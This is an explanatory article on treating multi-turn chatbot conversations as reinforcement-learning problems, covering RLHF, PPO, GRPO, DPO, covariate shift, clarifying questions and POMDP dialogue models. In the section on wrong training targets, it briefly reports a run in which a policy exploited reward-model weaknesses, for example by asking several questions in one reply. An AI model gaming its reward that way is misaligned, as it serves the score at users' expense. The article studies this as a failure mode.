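# Multi-turn dialogue as a reinforcement-learning problem: what changes when the user's replies alter the state

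## How training treats a single reply as a decision problem

A conversational language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. It first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then to imitate example replies. After that, it usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. This last stage needs a decision problem, which specifies precisely what information the model has, what it can do, what happens next and what counts as success. The usual decision problem covers one reply to one prompt. But people often talk to these models over several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), and what the model writes in one turn affects what the user writes in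 the next. How far the one-reply problem can be extended to cover this depends on its details.

### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose a user writes "My knee hurts after running. What should I do?" and the model replies "Rest for two days." If each word, the full stop and the invisible marker that ends the reply count as one token each, the reply has six tokens.

Reinforcement learning describes a sequence of choices as a Markov decision process (MDP). The *state* is the information the next choice depends on, here the user's question and the reply so far. The *action* is the next token. The *policy*, here the language model, gives every possible action a probability in every state. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next after an action, the *reward* is a number received after an action, and the *horizon* is the number of actions before the episode ends. "Markov" means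 that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*), so earlier events matter only to the extent that the state records them.

The policy's aim is a high *return*, the sum of rewards still to come. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can shrink later rewards, although Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that nearly all language-model training sets it to 1, which means no shrinking. Three further quantities follow from the return:

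- The Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.
- The value, $V(s)$, is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.
- The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

Suppose the reply so far reads "Rest for", and the policy gives "two" and "ten" a probability of one half each. If replies that continue with "two" score 0.8 on average and those that continue with "ten" score 0.4, these averages are the two Q-values. The value of the state is their average, 0.6, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Training then makes "two" more likely in that state and "ten" less likely. Using the raw scores instead of the advantages would still move the policy in the right direction on average, but with more noise, because both scores are positive and each token would be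 made more likely whenever it was sampled.

### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a reward from people's judgments about which of two replies they prefer. This helps with tasks such as giving advice about a knee, where nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known early recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The recipe starts with fine-tuning on example replies, followed by three more steps.

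1. **Comparisons.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and for each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the raw material is noisy.
2. **A reward model.** A second network reads a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and produces a single number, $r(x,y)$. Training fits these numbers to the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.
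3. **Optimization with a penalty.** The language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher, minus a charge for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the model as it stood before this step.

In symbols, the last step looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

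The second term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

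Some later methods omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which is designed for mathematical reasoning with tools. This can be risky. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty from several standard algorithms on a set of visual reasoning problems, and most of them collapsed during training. To prevent this, they limited how far the policy may move in each update, without bringing back the fixed reference model.

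Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is one of three algorithms that recur in this literature. It raises or lowers the probability of each action according to the action's estimated advantage, but removes the incentive to move that probability more than a set percentage from its old value (20% in the paper's best-performing setting). It also uses a second learned network to estimate $V(s)$.

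*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a second network to estimate value. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same prompt (64 in that paper) and subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score. It then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores and uses the result as the advantage of every token in the reply.

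Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model or new replies generated during training. It makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's. PPO and GRPO dominate current reinforcement-learning pipelines, according to Yang and colleagues.

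### One action or six

The knee example treated each token as an action. Much of the literature instead treats the whole reply as a single action, which makes the problem a *contextual bandit*. The policy receives a context, takes one action and gets a reward, and the episode ends. InstructGPT's training environment works this way. It presents a random customer prompt, takes one reply, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. This was a natural design for OpenAI's customers at the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that only 8.4% of the prompts in the reward-model dataset were chat, while the largest category, at 45.6%, was requests to generate text.

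The other framing is the *token-level MDP*. Applied to the same exchange, the two look like this:

| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP |
|---|---|---|
| State | The question about the knee | The question plus the reply so far, e.g. "Rest for" |
| Action | The whole reply | The next token, e.g. "two" |
| Transition | None; the episode ends | Append the token to the state |
| Reward | The score of the reply | Zero until the end marker, then the score of the reply |
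| Horizon | 1 | 6 |
| Q-value | The score itself | The average final score from this point on |

The two framings have action spaces of very different sizes. Chaudhari and colleagues cite a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA, so the token-level policy has 32,000 possible actions at each step. The bandit has about 10²⁷ possible actions among six-token replies alone. For a single reply, the two framings still define the same problem.

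Start with the probabilities. The model produces a reply by choosing each token given the ones before it, so the probability of the whole reply is the product of the token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In a general MDP, the probability of a sequence of events also includes a factor for each transition, because the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. Within a single reply, the state and action fully determine the next state. If the state is "Rest for" and the action is "two", the next state is always "Rest for two", so every transition factor equals 1 and drops out. The probability of passing through those six states is therefore the probability of writing that reply.

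Every token's reward is zero except the last token's, which is the score of the complete reply, $R(x,y)$. Without discounting, the return for the sequence is also $R(x,y)$. Since the probabilities and returns are the same in both framings, the expected return and the best policy are too. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) rewrites the whole-reply objective in token-level form in the same way.

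Even the basic training update coincides. The simplest policy-gradient method shifts the model's parameters in proportion to the score times the gradient of the log-probability of the reply. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum:

$$R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The left side is the bandit update and the right side is the token-level update. The equality still holds with the KL penalty, because the log-ratio between policy and reference for the whole reply is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens.

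The agreement holds only under certain assumptions. One is that rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a six-token reply would keep about 95% of its score and a 200-token reply about 14%, which would push the token-level policy, but not the bandit policy, toward shorter replies. Rewards for individual tokens or steps can also break the agreement, unless they add up to the score of the whole reply. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) replaces the single score with a reward defined token by token, and *DeepSeekMath* tries a variant of GRPO in which a model scores each step of a mathematical solution.

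Even when the assumptions hold and the framings agree on which policy is best, the bandit gives an algorithm less information for finding it. In the bandit, the Q-value of a reply is just its reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) stress in *From r to Q\** that a token's Q-value can differ from its reward in the token-level MDP. The token "two" earns no reward when the model writes it, but it has a Q-value because it changes the expected final score. Rafailov and colleagues also point to an oddity in ordinary RLHF with PPO, which learns its reward model as though for a bandit and then estimates values and optimizes token by token.

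Researchers disagree about whether it is worth treating each token as a separate action. *Back to Basics* (2024) suggests that modeling the entire reply as one action may be more appropriate when only the full sequence receives a reward. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects that this bandit view leaves no room for feedback on individual token choices. Basic GRPO falls between the two views. It adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens but gives every token in a reply the same advantage, so it does not distinguish which tokens earned the score. For one short reply, the dispute is mostly about how fast and how steadily a model learns. It matters more over a long conversation, where a single score may have to cover many replies.

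### The user's next message

In both framings, the episode ends at the reply's end marker. Chaudhari and colleagues say they consider only one turn of interaction between user and model, for simplicity. Liu and colleagues note that they can omit the transition rule for single-turn dialogue when the whole reply is the action. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of the bandit framing is that the learner need not explore how the environment behaves, since its behaviour is deterministic.

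The equivalence holds even if the prompt $x$ contains ten earlier turns. But it requires that $x$ come from a source the policy cannot influence, such as a file of stored prompts, so the model's replies during training do not affect which prompt it gets next.

With a person at the other end, they do. The runner reads "Rest for two days." and may write "I have a race on Saturday", or "It's swollen and I can't bend it", or nothing at all. The model did not choose those words, and it cannot obtain them by appending a token to what it has already written. At best it can attach probabilities to them, and the probabilities depend on its own reply. Had it asked "Is the knee swollen?", it would very likely have learned about the swelling in the next message. (In a turn-level MDP, the natural extension, each reply is an action and the user's answer is part of the transition.)

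The human comparisons have the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues prove in their DPO paper that adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences the reward predicts nor the policy that is best under it. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt therefore cannot determine that term. This is harmless for a single reply, because the policy does not affect which prompt it gets. When a reply influences the next prompt, it matters a good deal whether a conversation in which the user has mentioned the swelling is better than one in which the user has gone off to rest, and ranking replies within either conversation cannot show which is better.

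## What goes wrong when each reply is trained on a fixed history

A user's next message depends on what the model wrote, so a decision problem for conversations needs a rule for how users respond. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) supplies one by treating each turn as a single step of a Markov decision process (MDP). That rule makes it possible to identify two problems with training each reply on a stored conversation, either of which can occur without the other. The model trains on histories it may not meet in use, and the score it learns from may leave out what happens after the reply.

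### The conversation as a turn-level MDP

Call the user's $h$-th message $x_h$ and the model's reply to it $y_h$. The turn-level MDP then has these parts:

- The state is the transcript up to and including the latest user message, $s_h = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{h-1}, y_{h-1}, x_h)$.
- The action is the whole reply, $y_h$.
- The transition is the user's response. The next message $x_{h+1}$ comes from a probability distribution $T(\cdot\mid s_h, y_h)$, and the next state is the old transcript with $y_h$ and $x_{h+1}$ added at the end.
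- The reward is one score for the whole conversation, which arrives after the last turn, $H$. Other versions score every turn and add up the scores.

After the reply "Rest for two days," $T$ might assign probability 0.2 to a message about Saturday's race, 0.1 to one about swelling and 0.5 to silence, with the rest spread over everything else the runner might write. These transitions are random and have no known formula, unlike those inside a single reply, so sampling from $T$ requires a person or a user simulator (a language model that plays the user). Using the transcript as the state also assumes that it contains everything relevant about the user, which may be false if the user has unstated intentions.

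The Q-value of a reply, $Q_h^\pi(s_h, y_h)$, now averages the final score over the user's possible reactions as well as the model's later replies.

The easiest way to apply a single-reply algorithm to conversations is *last-turn training*. The developer takes a stored conversation, treats everything before the final reply as the prompt, and optimizes only that reply. The earlier replies in such a *recorded history* came from people or another model. Gao and colleagues point out that the DPO paper used this approach on a dataset of multi-turn dialogues. The approach is still in use. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a main training setup much like this, in which a model generates one new response to a history from the dataset and a reward model scores it.

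### Wrong histories and wrong targets

Suppose a developer replaces an old policy $\pi$ with a new one, $\pi'$. An identity known as the performance difference lemma gives the exact change in the average score. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of its first sources, and Gao and colleagues state it for conversations:

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[A_h^{\pi}(s_h,y_h)\big].$$

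Here $J(\pi)$ is the average total score of conversations that $\pi$ conducts, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}$ is an average over conversations that $\pi'$ conducts. The transcripts at turn $h$ therefore come from $d_h^{\pi'}$, the distribution in which $\pi'$ has written all the earlier replies. The advantage $A_h^{\pi}$ is defined with the old policy, $\pi$, writing every reply after turn $h$.

To see why the identity holds, suppose the new policy writes the first $h$ replies and the old policy writes the rest. Moving the switch from after turn $h-1$ to after turn $h$ changes only which policy writes reply $h$, and the average effect of that change is the $h$-th term of the sum. Moving the switch one turn at a time from the start of the conversation to the end replaces the old policy with the new one, so these effects add up to the total difference.

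Last-turn training maximizes something else:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\; y\sim \pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r(s,y)\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of recorded histories and $r(s,y)$ is the immediate score of the reply. Compared with the lemma, this has $D$ in place of $d_h^{\pi'}$. A difference between the histories in training and those in use is called *covariate shift*. It also has the immediate score in place of the advantage, and so in place of the Q-value, since subtracting the state's average does not change how replies rank.

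Training on *on-policy histories*, which the model itself produces in conversation with a real or simulated user, does not match the lemma exactly either. The new policy doesn't exist until after the update, so the histories come from the previous policy. If each update is small, the two policies produce similar histories.

The immediate score is the right target for the last reply in a conversation. Nothing follows that reply, so its Q-value is the score of the finished conversation. Problems arise when the model applies what it learned from last replies to earlier ones, or when the developer cuts a conversation off partway and treats the cut as the end.

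Gao and colleagues built training methods that vary the two ingredients separately. In each of the four below, the model being trained writes the replies that it learns from:

| | Train only the final reply | Train replies at any turn on the outcome of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | Last-Turn-Mixed | Multi-Turn-Mixed |
| On-policy history | Last-Turn-Online | REFUEL, their own method |

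REFUEL estimates the effect of a reply in the middle of a conversation by generating two replies to the same transcript, continuing both conversations to the end and comparing the final scores. The difference between the scores is, on average, the difference between the two replies' Q-values. In experiments with a simulated user, changing either ingredient alone raised the average win rate over Last-Turn-Mixed, and changing both raised it further.

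### A clarifying question that raters mark down

Clarifying questions are the clearest example of how an immediate score can mislead. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) notes that users normally want a chatbot to answer directly, but asking for more detail may be better when the chatbot lacks the information to answer well. A rater can hardly tell whether asking was better without seeing how the user responds to the question and how the chatbot uses that response.

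In an invented example, a request has two equally likely meanings. A rater who sees only the first reply scores a direct answer 0.6 and a clarifying question 0.3. If the model answers at once, it guesses the right meaning half the time. After a wrong guess, 40% of users correct it and the rest leave, and the second answer is right 90% of the time. If the model asks first, 90% of users reply, and the answer that follows is right 90% of the time. Success earns 1. Each clarifying question subtracts 0.05, whether or not the user replies, and so does each correction.

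| | Answer at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's score | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Success with the first reply | 0.5 | 0 |
| Success with the second reply | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Average cost of extra turns | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Q-value | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Answering gets the higher immediate score but is the wrong action. A more careful rater would not help if they still judged only the first reply, because even a perfect measurement of what that reply achieved on its own would give 0.5 for answering and −0.05 for asking.

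Whether asking is better depends on how many users leave after a clarifying question. If 30% leave instead of 10%, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.58, and answering is better. The two actions are equally good when 20% leave. That percentage is part of $T$, and a rater can't determine it from the text of either reply.

The same example can separate the two errors. Suppose first that the model trains only on transcripts of its own live conversations, which removes covariate shift, but the developer still uses the rater's scores of 0.6 and 0.3. The model learns to answer immediately and loses 0.09 per conversation compared with asking.

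Now suppose that the scores are the true Q-values, 0.67 and 0.76, but the recorded histories come from an older assistant that never asked questions. The model correctly learns to ask, but no training transcript includes a question from the assistant and the user's reply, so nothing checks how the update changes its behaviour there. Suppose it gets worse at using the user's reply, and its accuracy after a question falls from 90% to 70%. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.58, so the new policy does worse than the old one, which always answered. The lemma splits this loss by turn. The decision to ask contributes +0.09 and the weaker second reply contributes 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.18, which add up to the total change of 0.58 − 0.67 = −0.09.

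Something like the wrong-target case has occurred in real training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* includes a multi-turn run in which the policy continues its own conversations with a simulated user and receives the average of the reward model's scores for its replies. Even with its own conversations as the history, the policy exploited some of the same weaknesses in the reward model as it had in single-turn training, for example by asking several questions in one reply.

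### How an early mistake spreads

Covariate shift was a known problem in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's actions, long before it came up in chatbots. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that a learned policy influences the inputs it later has to act on. A program that learns to drive by copying an expert may see only the middle of the road during training. If it then drifts toward the edge, it has no examples of how to get back, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

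*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how far mistakes can compound. If a policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps when it is in control (here $T$ is the number of steps, not the user's response distribution). In some problems, the number of mistakes does grow with the square of $T$.

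For a conversation of ten turns with a 2% chance of error at each turn, two simple cases show the range:

- If errors stay isolated, the expected number of failed turns is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.
- If one error spoils its own turn and every later one, turn $h$ fails unless all turns so far have gone well. The expected number of failed turns is $\sum_{h=1}^{10}(1-0.98^h)$, or about 1.04.

The chance of at least one error is about 18% in both cases, but each error ruins more turns when errors spread. Over twenty turns, the expected number of failed turns doubles to 0.4 if errors are isolated and rises to about 3.7 if they spread.

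Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, carry this analysis over to dialogue. Their example is a model that tutors a student in mathematics. The tutor makes a small logical error in the first turn, and the student points it out or becomes confused. If the training conversations all came from expert tutors, the model has never had to answer a student whom it has itself confused, and it may make things worse. They prove that the scores of two policies can differ by at most

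$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn and $\varepsilon_i$ measures how differently the policies reply at turn $i$, on histories that one of them (for example, the one behind the recorded data) produces. In a ten-turn conversation, a deviation in the first turn counts ten times and one in the last turn counts once.

Wang and colleagues take this to show that errors from training on recorded histories compound quadratically, so that small early deviations add up to a large loss. The theorem is weaker than that. It holds for any two policies, including one that learned entirely from its own conversations, and it gives an upper bound on the difference without showing that a typical model comes near it. It also counts improvements as deviations. The theorem therefore shows that good replies on recorded histories do not guarantee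 good conversations, but not how much damage training on those histories does in practice.

How far errors spread depends largely on whether the conversation can recover. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound for a policy whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it creates. If one wrong action lowers the total reward by at most $u$, even when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the policy's total reward over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$ below the expert's. With $u = 1$, the ten-turn conversation loses at most 0.2. With $u = 10$, it could lose 2, which is no better than the quadratic bound. In dialogue, $u$ depends on the user as well as the model. It is low if the user responds to a bad reply with "No, I meant the other one", and high if the user gives up, because the value of every remaining turn is lost.

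Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The current policy acts, an expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the policy then trains on all the situations collected so far. Over several rounds, the training data comes to include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

Lauffer measured this drift directly in language models, although in coding agents rather than conversations with people. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, he trained smaller models to imitate a stronger one at fixing software bugs. He then converted the partial transcripts at each turn into numerical vectors and compared the student's distribution with the expert's. The gap grew steadily over the task, by similar amounts for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. When he compared the expert's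 transcripts with each other, the gap stayed close to zero, so the growth wasn't just the natural spread of long transcripts.

His results also complicate the case for on-policy data. Training the student to imitate its own complete transcripts often made it worse, even though he kept only those that had fixed the bug, because they contained bad habits such as repeated or unnecessary file reads. It worked better to let the student begin a task, have the expert take over partway through, and train only on the expert's part. The student then learned good actions for situations that its own actions had led to. These results support using on-policy histories, but not imitating everything the model did in them.

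### When training one reply at a time is correct

Last-turn training gives exactly the right answer under either of two sets of conditions.

The immediate score and the Q-value rank replies in the same order when the user's messages don't depend on the model's replies. For example, suppose the user reads out a prepared list of unrelated quiz questions. Question four will be the same whatever the model answers to question three, so everything after the reply adds the same amount to the total whichever reply the model gives. The Q-value is then the immediate score plus a constant.

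Strictly, this also requires that the score of a reply does not depend on the model's earlier replies, which remain in the transcript. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports that its model often began replies with "Okay". A user who gets five such replies in a row might mind, even though a rater who sees only one after a stored history has no reason to. Gao and colleagues tested a version of the quiz case by taking all the user's questions from existing datasets in a fixed order, whatever the model answered. Their on-policy, multi-turn method still had the highest win rate. Fixing the user's questions in advance is therefore not enough if later replies build on earlier ones or if the reward covers the whole dialogue.

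The other set of conditions allows the user's replies to depend on the model's. It requires that the score for each reply already equals its Q-value, and that training covers the histories the model will meet in use. Gao and colleagues measure coverage as the ratio of how often a good policy would reach a given history to how often that history comes up in training. Their guarantee requires the largest such ratio to be finite. If a good policy would ask a question and no training conversation contains one, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply. Coverage is enough only if the model is flexible enough to reply well to every history. If replying better to some histories means replying worse to others, their proportions in the training data matter too.

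Code generation comes closer to this than most conversations do. In *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a program, sees one of the tests it failed and tries again. The reward for each attempt is the share of hidden tests it passes. A bad attempt doesn't necessarily prevent a good one on the next turn, so Chen and colleagues, following earlier work, assume that a poor program reduces the total reward only by the difference between its own reward and the best available at that turn. If this holds, the best choice at every turn is to write the program with the highest immediate reward.

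They therefore collect attempts of up to three turns from a reference model, cut them at each turn, and train the model to write only the next program given the history so far. On a coding benchmark, this matched two methods that ran full multi-turn attempts throughout training. They also prove that the gap between their objective and the multi-turn one is at most proportional to $T\sqrt{\eta}$ if the model's KL divergence from the reference model never exceeds $\eta$, where $T$ is again the number of turns. The reason is that a model that stays close to the reference model will produce similar histories.

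Chen and colleagues define this property, *one-step recoverability*, to mean that no action loses more than 1 compared with the best action, on a scale where 1 is the largest reward for a turn. That limit is not enough to justify choosing the highest immediate reward. In the clarifying-question example, no reply can lose more than 1 either, because success is worth only 1, yet choosing the highest immediate reward leads to the wrong action. The justification comes from the stronger assumption that an attempt now does not change the best result achievable later. This assumption can fail in dialogue because a user may not come back after a bad reply, whereas a test suite returns feedback however bad the program was.

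The best defence of last-turn training for ordinary conversation is that raters comparing two replies may already be thinking about where each one leads. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people's preferences reflect how far each option falls short of the best possible behaviour. A reward model trained on those preferences approximates the optimal advantage, even though its developers believe they are learning an immediate reward. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn would then be the right policy, with no planning required. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, likewise argue that people often judge by anticipating outcomes and comparing them with alternatives.

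A rater who looks ahead must imagine how some model will behave later, and the rating depends on which model they imagine. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes an action's value when the best possible policy follows it from its value when the actual policy does. In the clarifying-question example, a rater who imagines a capable model values the question at 0.76. But the question is worth only 0.58 for a model that gets 70% of its answers right after asking, so training on that rating would push this model toward the worse action.

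Raters may also be unable to see this far ahead without help. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) argues that raters find it difficult to judge the value of a clarifying question when they compare single replies. It proposes having them answer the question and read the model's next reply before stating a preference. Models trained on these two-turn judgments answered ambiguous factual questions better than models trained on the usual single-turn judgments. It seems that scores can reflect a reply's later effects, but part of the conversation has to take place before raters give them.

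Training one reply at a time also takes less time and hardware. Chen and colleagues note that the time needed to generate a full attempt grows in proportion to its number of turns, and that an earlier project used 288 graphics processors to train a model of 8 billion parameters on multi-turn coding. Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, point out that a policy which is perfect on short-term feedback is usually far better than a random one, though it can be substantially worse in the long term. They add that short-term feedback is much more plentiful. In a constructed example with 50 parameters, learning 49 of them from short-term feedback reduced the long-term data needed to learn the last one by about 98%. This supports last-turn training as a first stage, provided that most of what makes a reply good in the short term also makes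 it good in the long term.

Finally, any history can be replayed as a prompt. Gao and colleagues observe that returning to an earlier state is a strong assumption in most of reinforcement learning (a robot that has dropped a cup can't easily go back to holding it), but easy with text. A developer can record the current model's conversations with users, use any part of them as a prompt, and train new replies from that point. If the developer updates the recordings often, they stay close to the histories the current model encounters, which removes most of the covariate shift without live conversation during training.

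Replay helps much less with the target, because it restores the transcript but not the person. A developer can return to the runner's first message and have the model write "Is the knee swollen?" instead of "Rest for two days," but the log contains only what the runner wrote after being told to rest.

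## When the transcript contains everything the next decision needs

The state of an MDP has to contain everything in the past that helps to predict what happens next. A transcript meets this condition if the model sees all of it and the population of users stays the same, even though it doesn't record what the user wants. For example, two runners with sore knees may type the same words when one is desperate to race on Saturday and the other wants an excuse to stop. The transcript can fail the condition when the model sees less than the user remembers, or when the model's earlier conversations affect who comes back.

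### Hidden aims and the Markov condition

For a conversation, the Markov condition requires that earlier transcripts and replies add nothing to a prediction based on the current transcript $s_h$ and the current reply $y_h$:

$$P(x_{h+1}\mid s_h,y_h,s_{h-1},y_{h-1},\dots)=P(x_{h+1}\mid s_h,y_h).$$

The full transcript meets this condition by construction, because it already contains all the earlier ones.

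The user's aim does affect the next message, but the model has to predict that message without seeing the aim. Suppose every conversation begins with a random draw of a user $u$ from a fixed population. The response distribution $T$ is then an average over the users who might have produced this transcript:

$$T(x\mid s,y)=\sum_u P(u\mid s)\,P(x\mid u,s,y).$$

An MDP also requires that $T$ stay the same while training changes the policy, and it does, because $P(u\mid s)$ does not depend on the policy. By Bayes' rule, $P(u\mid s)$ is proportional to how common user $u$ is, times the probabilities of that user's messages and of the model's replies. The model's replies depend only on the transcript, so their probabilities are the same for every user and cancel out. A reward that depends on a hidden aim, as it does with some simulated users, can also be averaged over users with the weights $P(u\mid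 s)$.

The cancellation can fail for recorded histories. If the earlier replies came from a support agent who could see the customer's account, those replies reflect facts missing from the transcript. A model that writes the same replies without that knowledge may get different reactions from customers.

The latest message alone does not meet the condition. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, give a sample call to NJFun, an early telephone system for finding things to do in New Jersey. The caller says "Yes" twice, once to confirm the town and once to confirm the time of day. A system that kept only the word "Yes" could not tell the two apart. Chatbot users also often write messages that depend on earlier turns. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly says that the whole context window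 is a Markov state, while the latest token is not.

The drawback of using the full transcript as the state is that states almost never repeat. Singh and colleagues estimated $T$ by dividing the number of times the system chose action $a$ in state $s$ and arrived in state $s'$ by the number of times it chose $a$ in $s$. With full transcripts as states, nearly every count after the opening would be zero or one. Even a coarse scheme with ten kinds of reply and ten kinds of user message has 100 possible histories after one turn and a trillion after six.

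Language models avoid counting because a neural network can apply what it learned from one transcript to similar ones, but they still have to learn which differences between transcripts matter. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) cites a result by Yuan and Xie that a compact Markov state reduces the data needed, because without one the number of action histories to cover can grow exponentially.

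### Replacing the transcript with a belief

The alternative is to treat the user's hidden aim or expertise as the state. The conversation is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the model receives evidence about the state but never observes it directly. The model can keep a *belief*, a probability for each possible hidden state.

Suppose novices and experts are equally common, and a user's message is a basic question with probability 0.6 from a novice and 0.1 from an expert. After one basic question, the belief that the user is a novice is

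$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.1}=\frac{0.30}{0.35}\approx0.86.$$

If both groups keep asking basic questions at the same rates, the next message is another basic question with probability 0.86 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.1, or about 0.53. Before the first question, this probability was 0.35. The transcript-level MDP gives the same 0.53, since its $T$ averages over the same two kinds of user.

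A clarifying question is useful because the answer changes the model's belief about the user. If the model now asks "Have you done this before?", and 95% of experts but only 10% of novices say yes, a yes lowers the belief that the user is a novice from 0.86 to 0.39. The model's replies can also change the hidden state. If an explanation teaches 20% of novices enough to behave like experts, the belief falls from 0.86 to 0.69 before the user responds.

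In this example, a single number can replace the whole transcript. But real users differ in far more than expertise, and nobody has a short list of everything that matters. A language model usually keeps no explicit belief about the user, so it has to infer what it can from the transcript each time it replies.

### From telephone systems to one-step training

Spoken-dialogue researchers treated conversations as sequential decisions long before language-model researchers did. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert were among the first to model dialogue as an MDP. Their paper, *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), argues that any dialogue system has a state space, a set of actions and a strategy, and that it becomes an MDP under additional assumptions about transitions and costs.

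NJFun was built on those assumptions. Its designers replaced the log of each call with a few features and let the system learn only how open-ended a question to ask and whether to confirm what it had heard. This still left 2⁴² possible policies, or about 4.4 trillion. During training, the system chose at random among options that would all make sense to a caller. Singh and colleagues then estimated the transitions by counting, computed the best policy for the resulting MDP and put it into service, where it raised the rate of completed tasks. The method depended on the designers' choice of features, since they might have left out one that the next decision needed.

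Speech recognition added another difficulty. In the sample call, the system transcribed "winetasting in Lambertville" as "wineries the in the Lambertville". Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, writes that such errors are widespread and that no system can detect them reliably, so the state of the conversation is never certain. This uncertainty made POMDPs a natural choice, and early trials on toy systems confirmed their benefits, but larger systems were harder. According to Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, exact POMDP models are computationally intractable, so practical systems need approximations.

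Typed chat removes the speech recognition problem, and a large language model needs neither hand-picked features nor a short menu of actions. But the contextual bandit normally used to train one also leaves out the user's response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this setup a "degenerate" MDP, but describes the training of tool-using agents as a POMDP.

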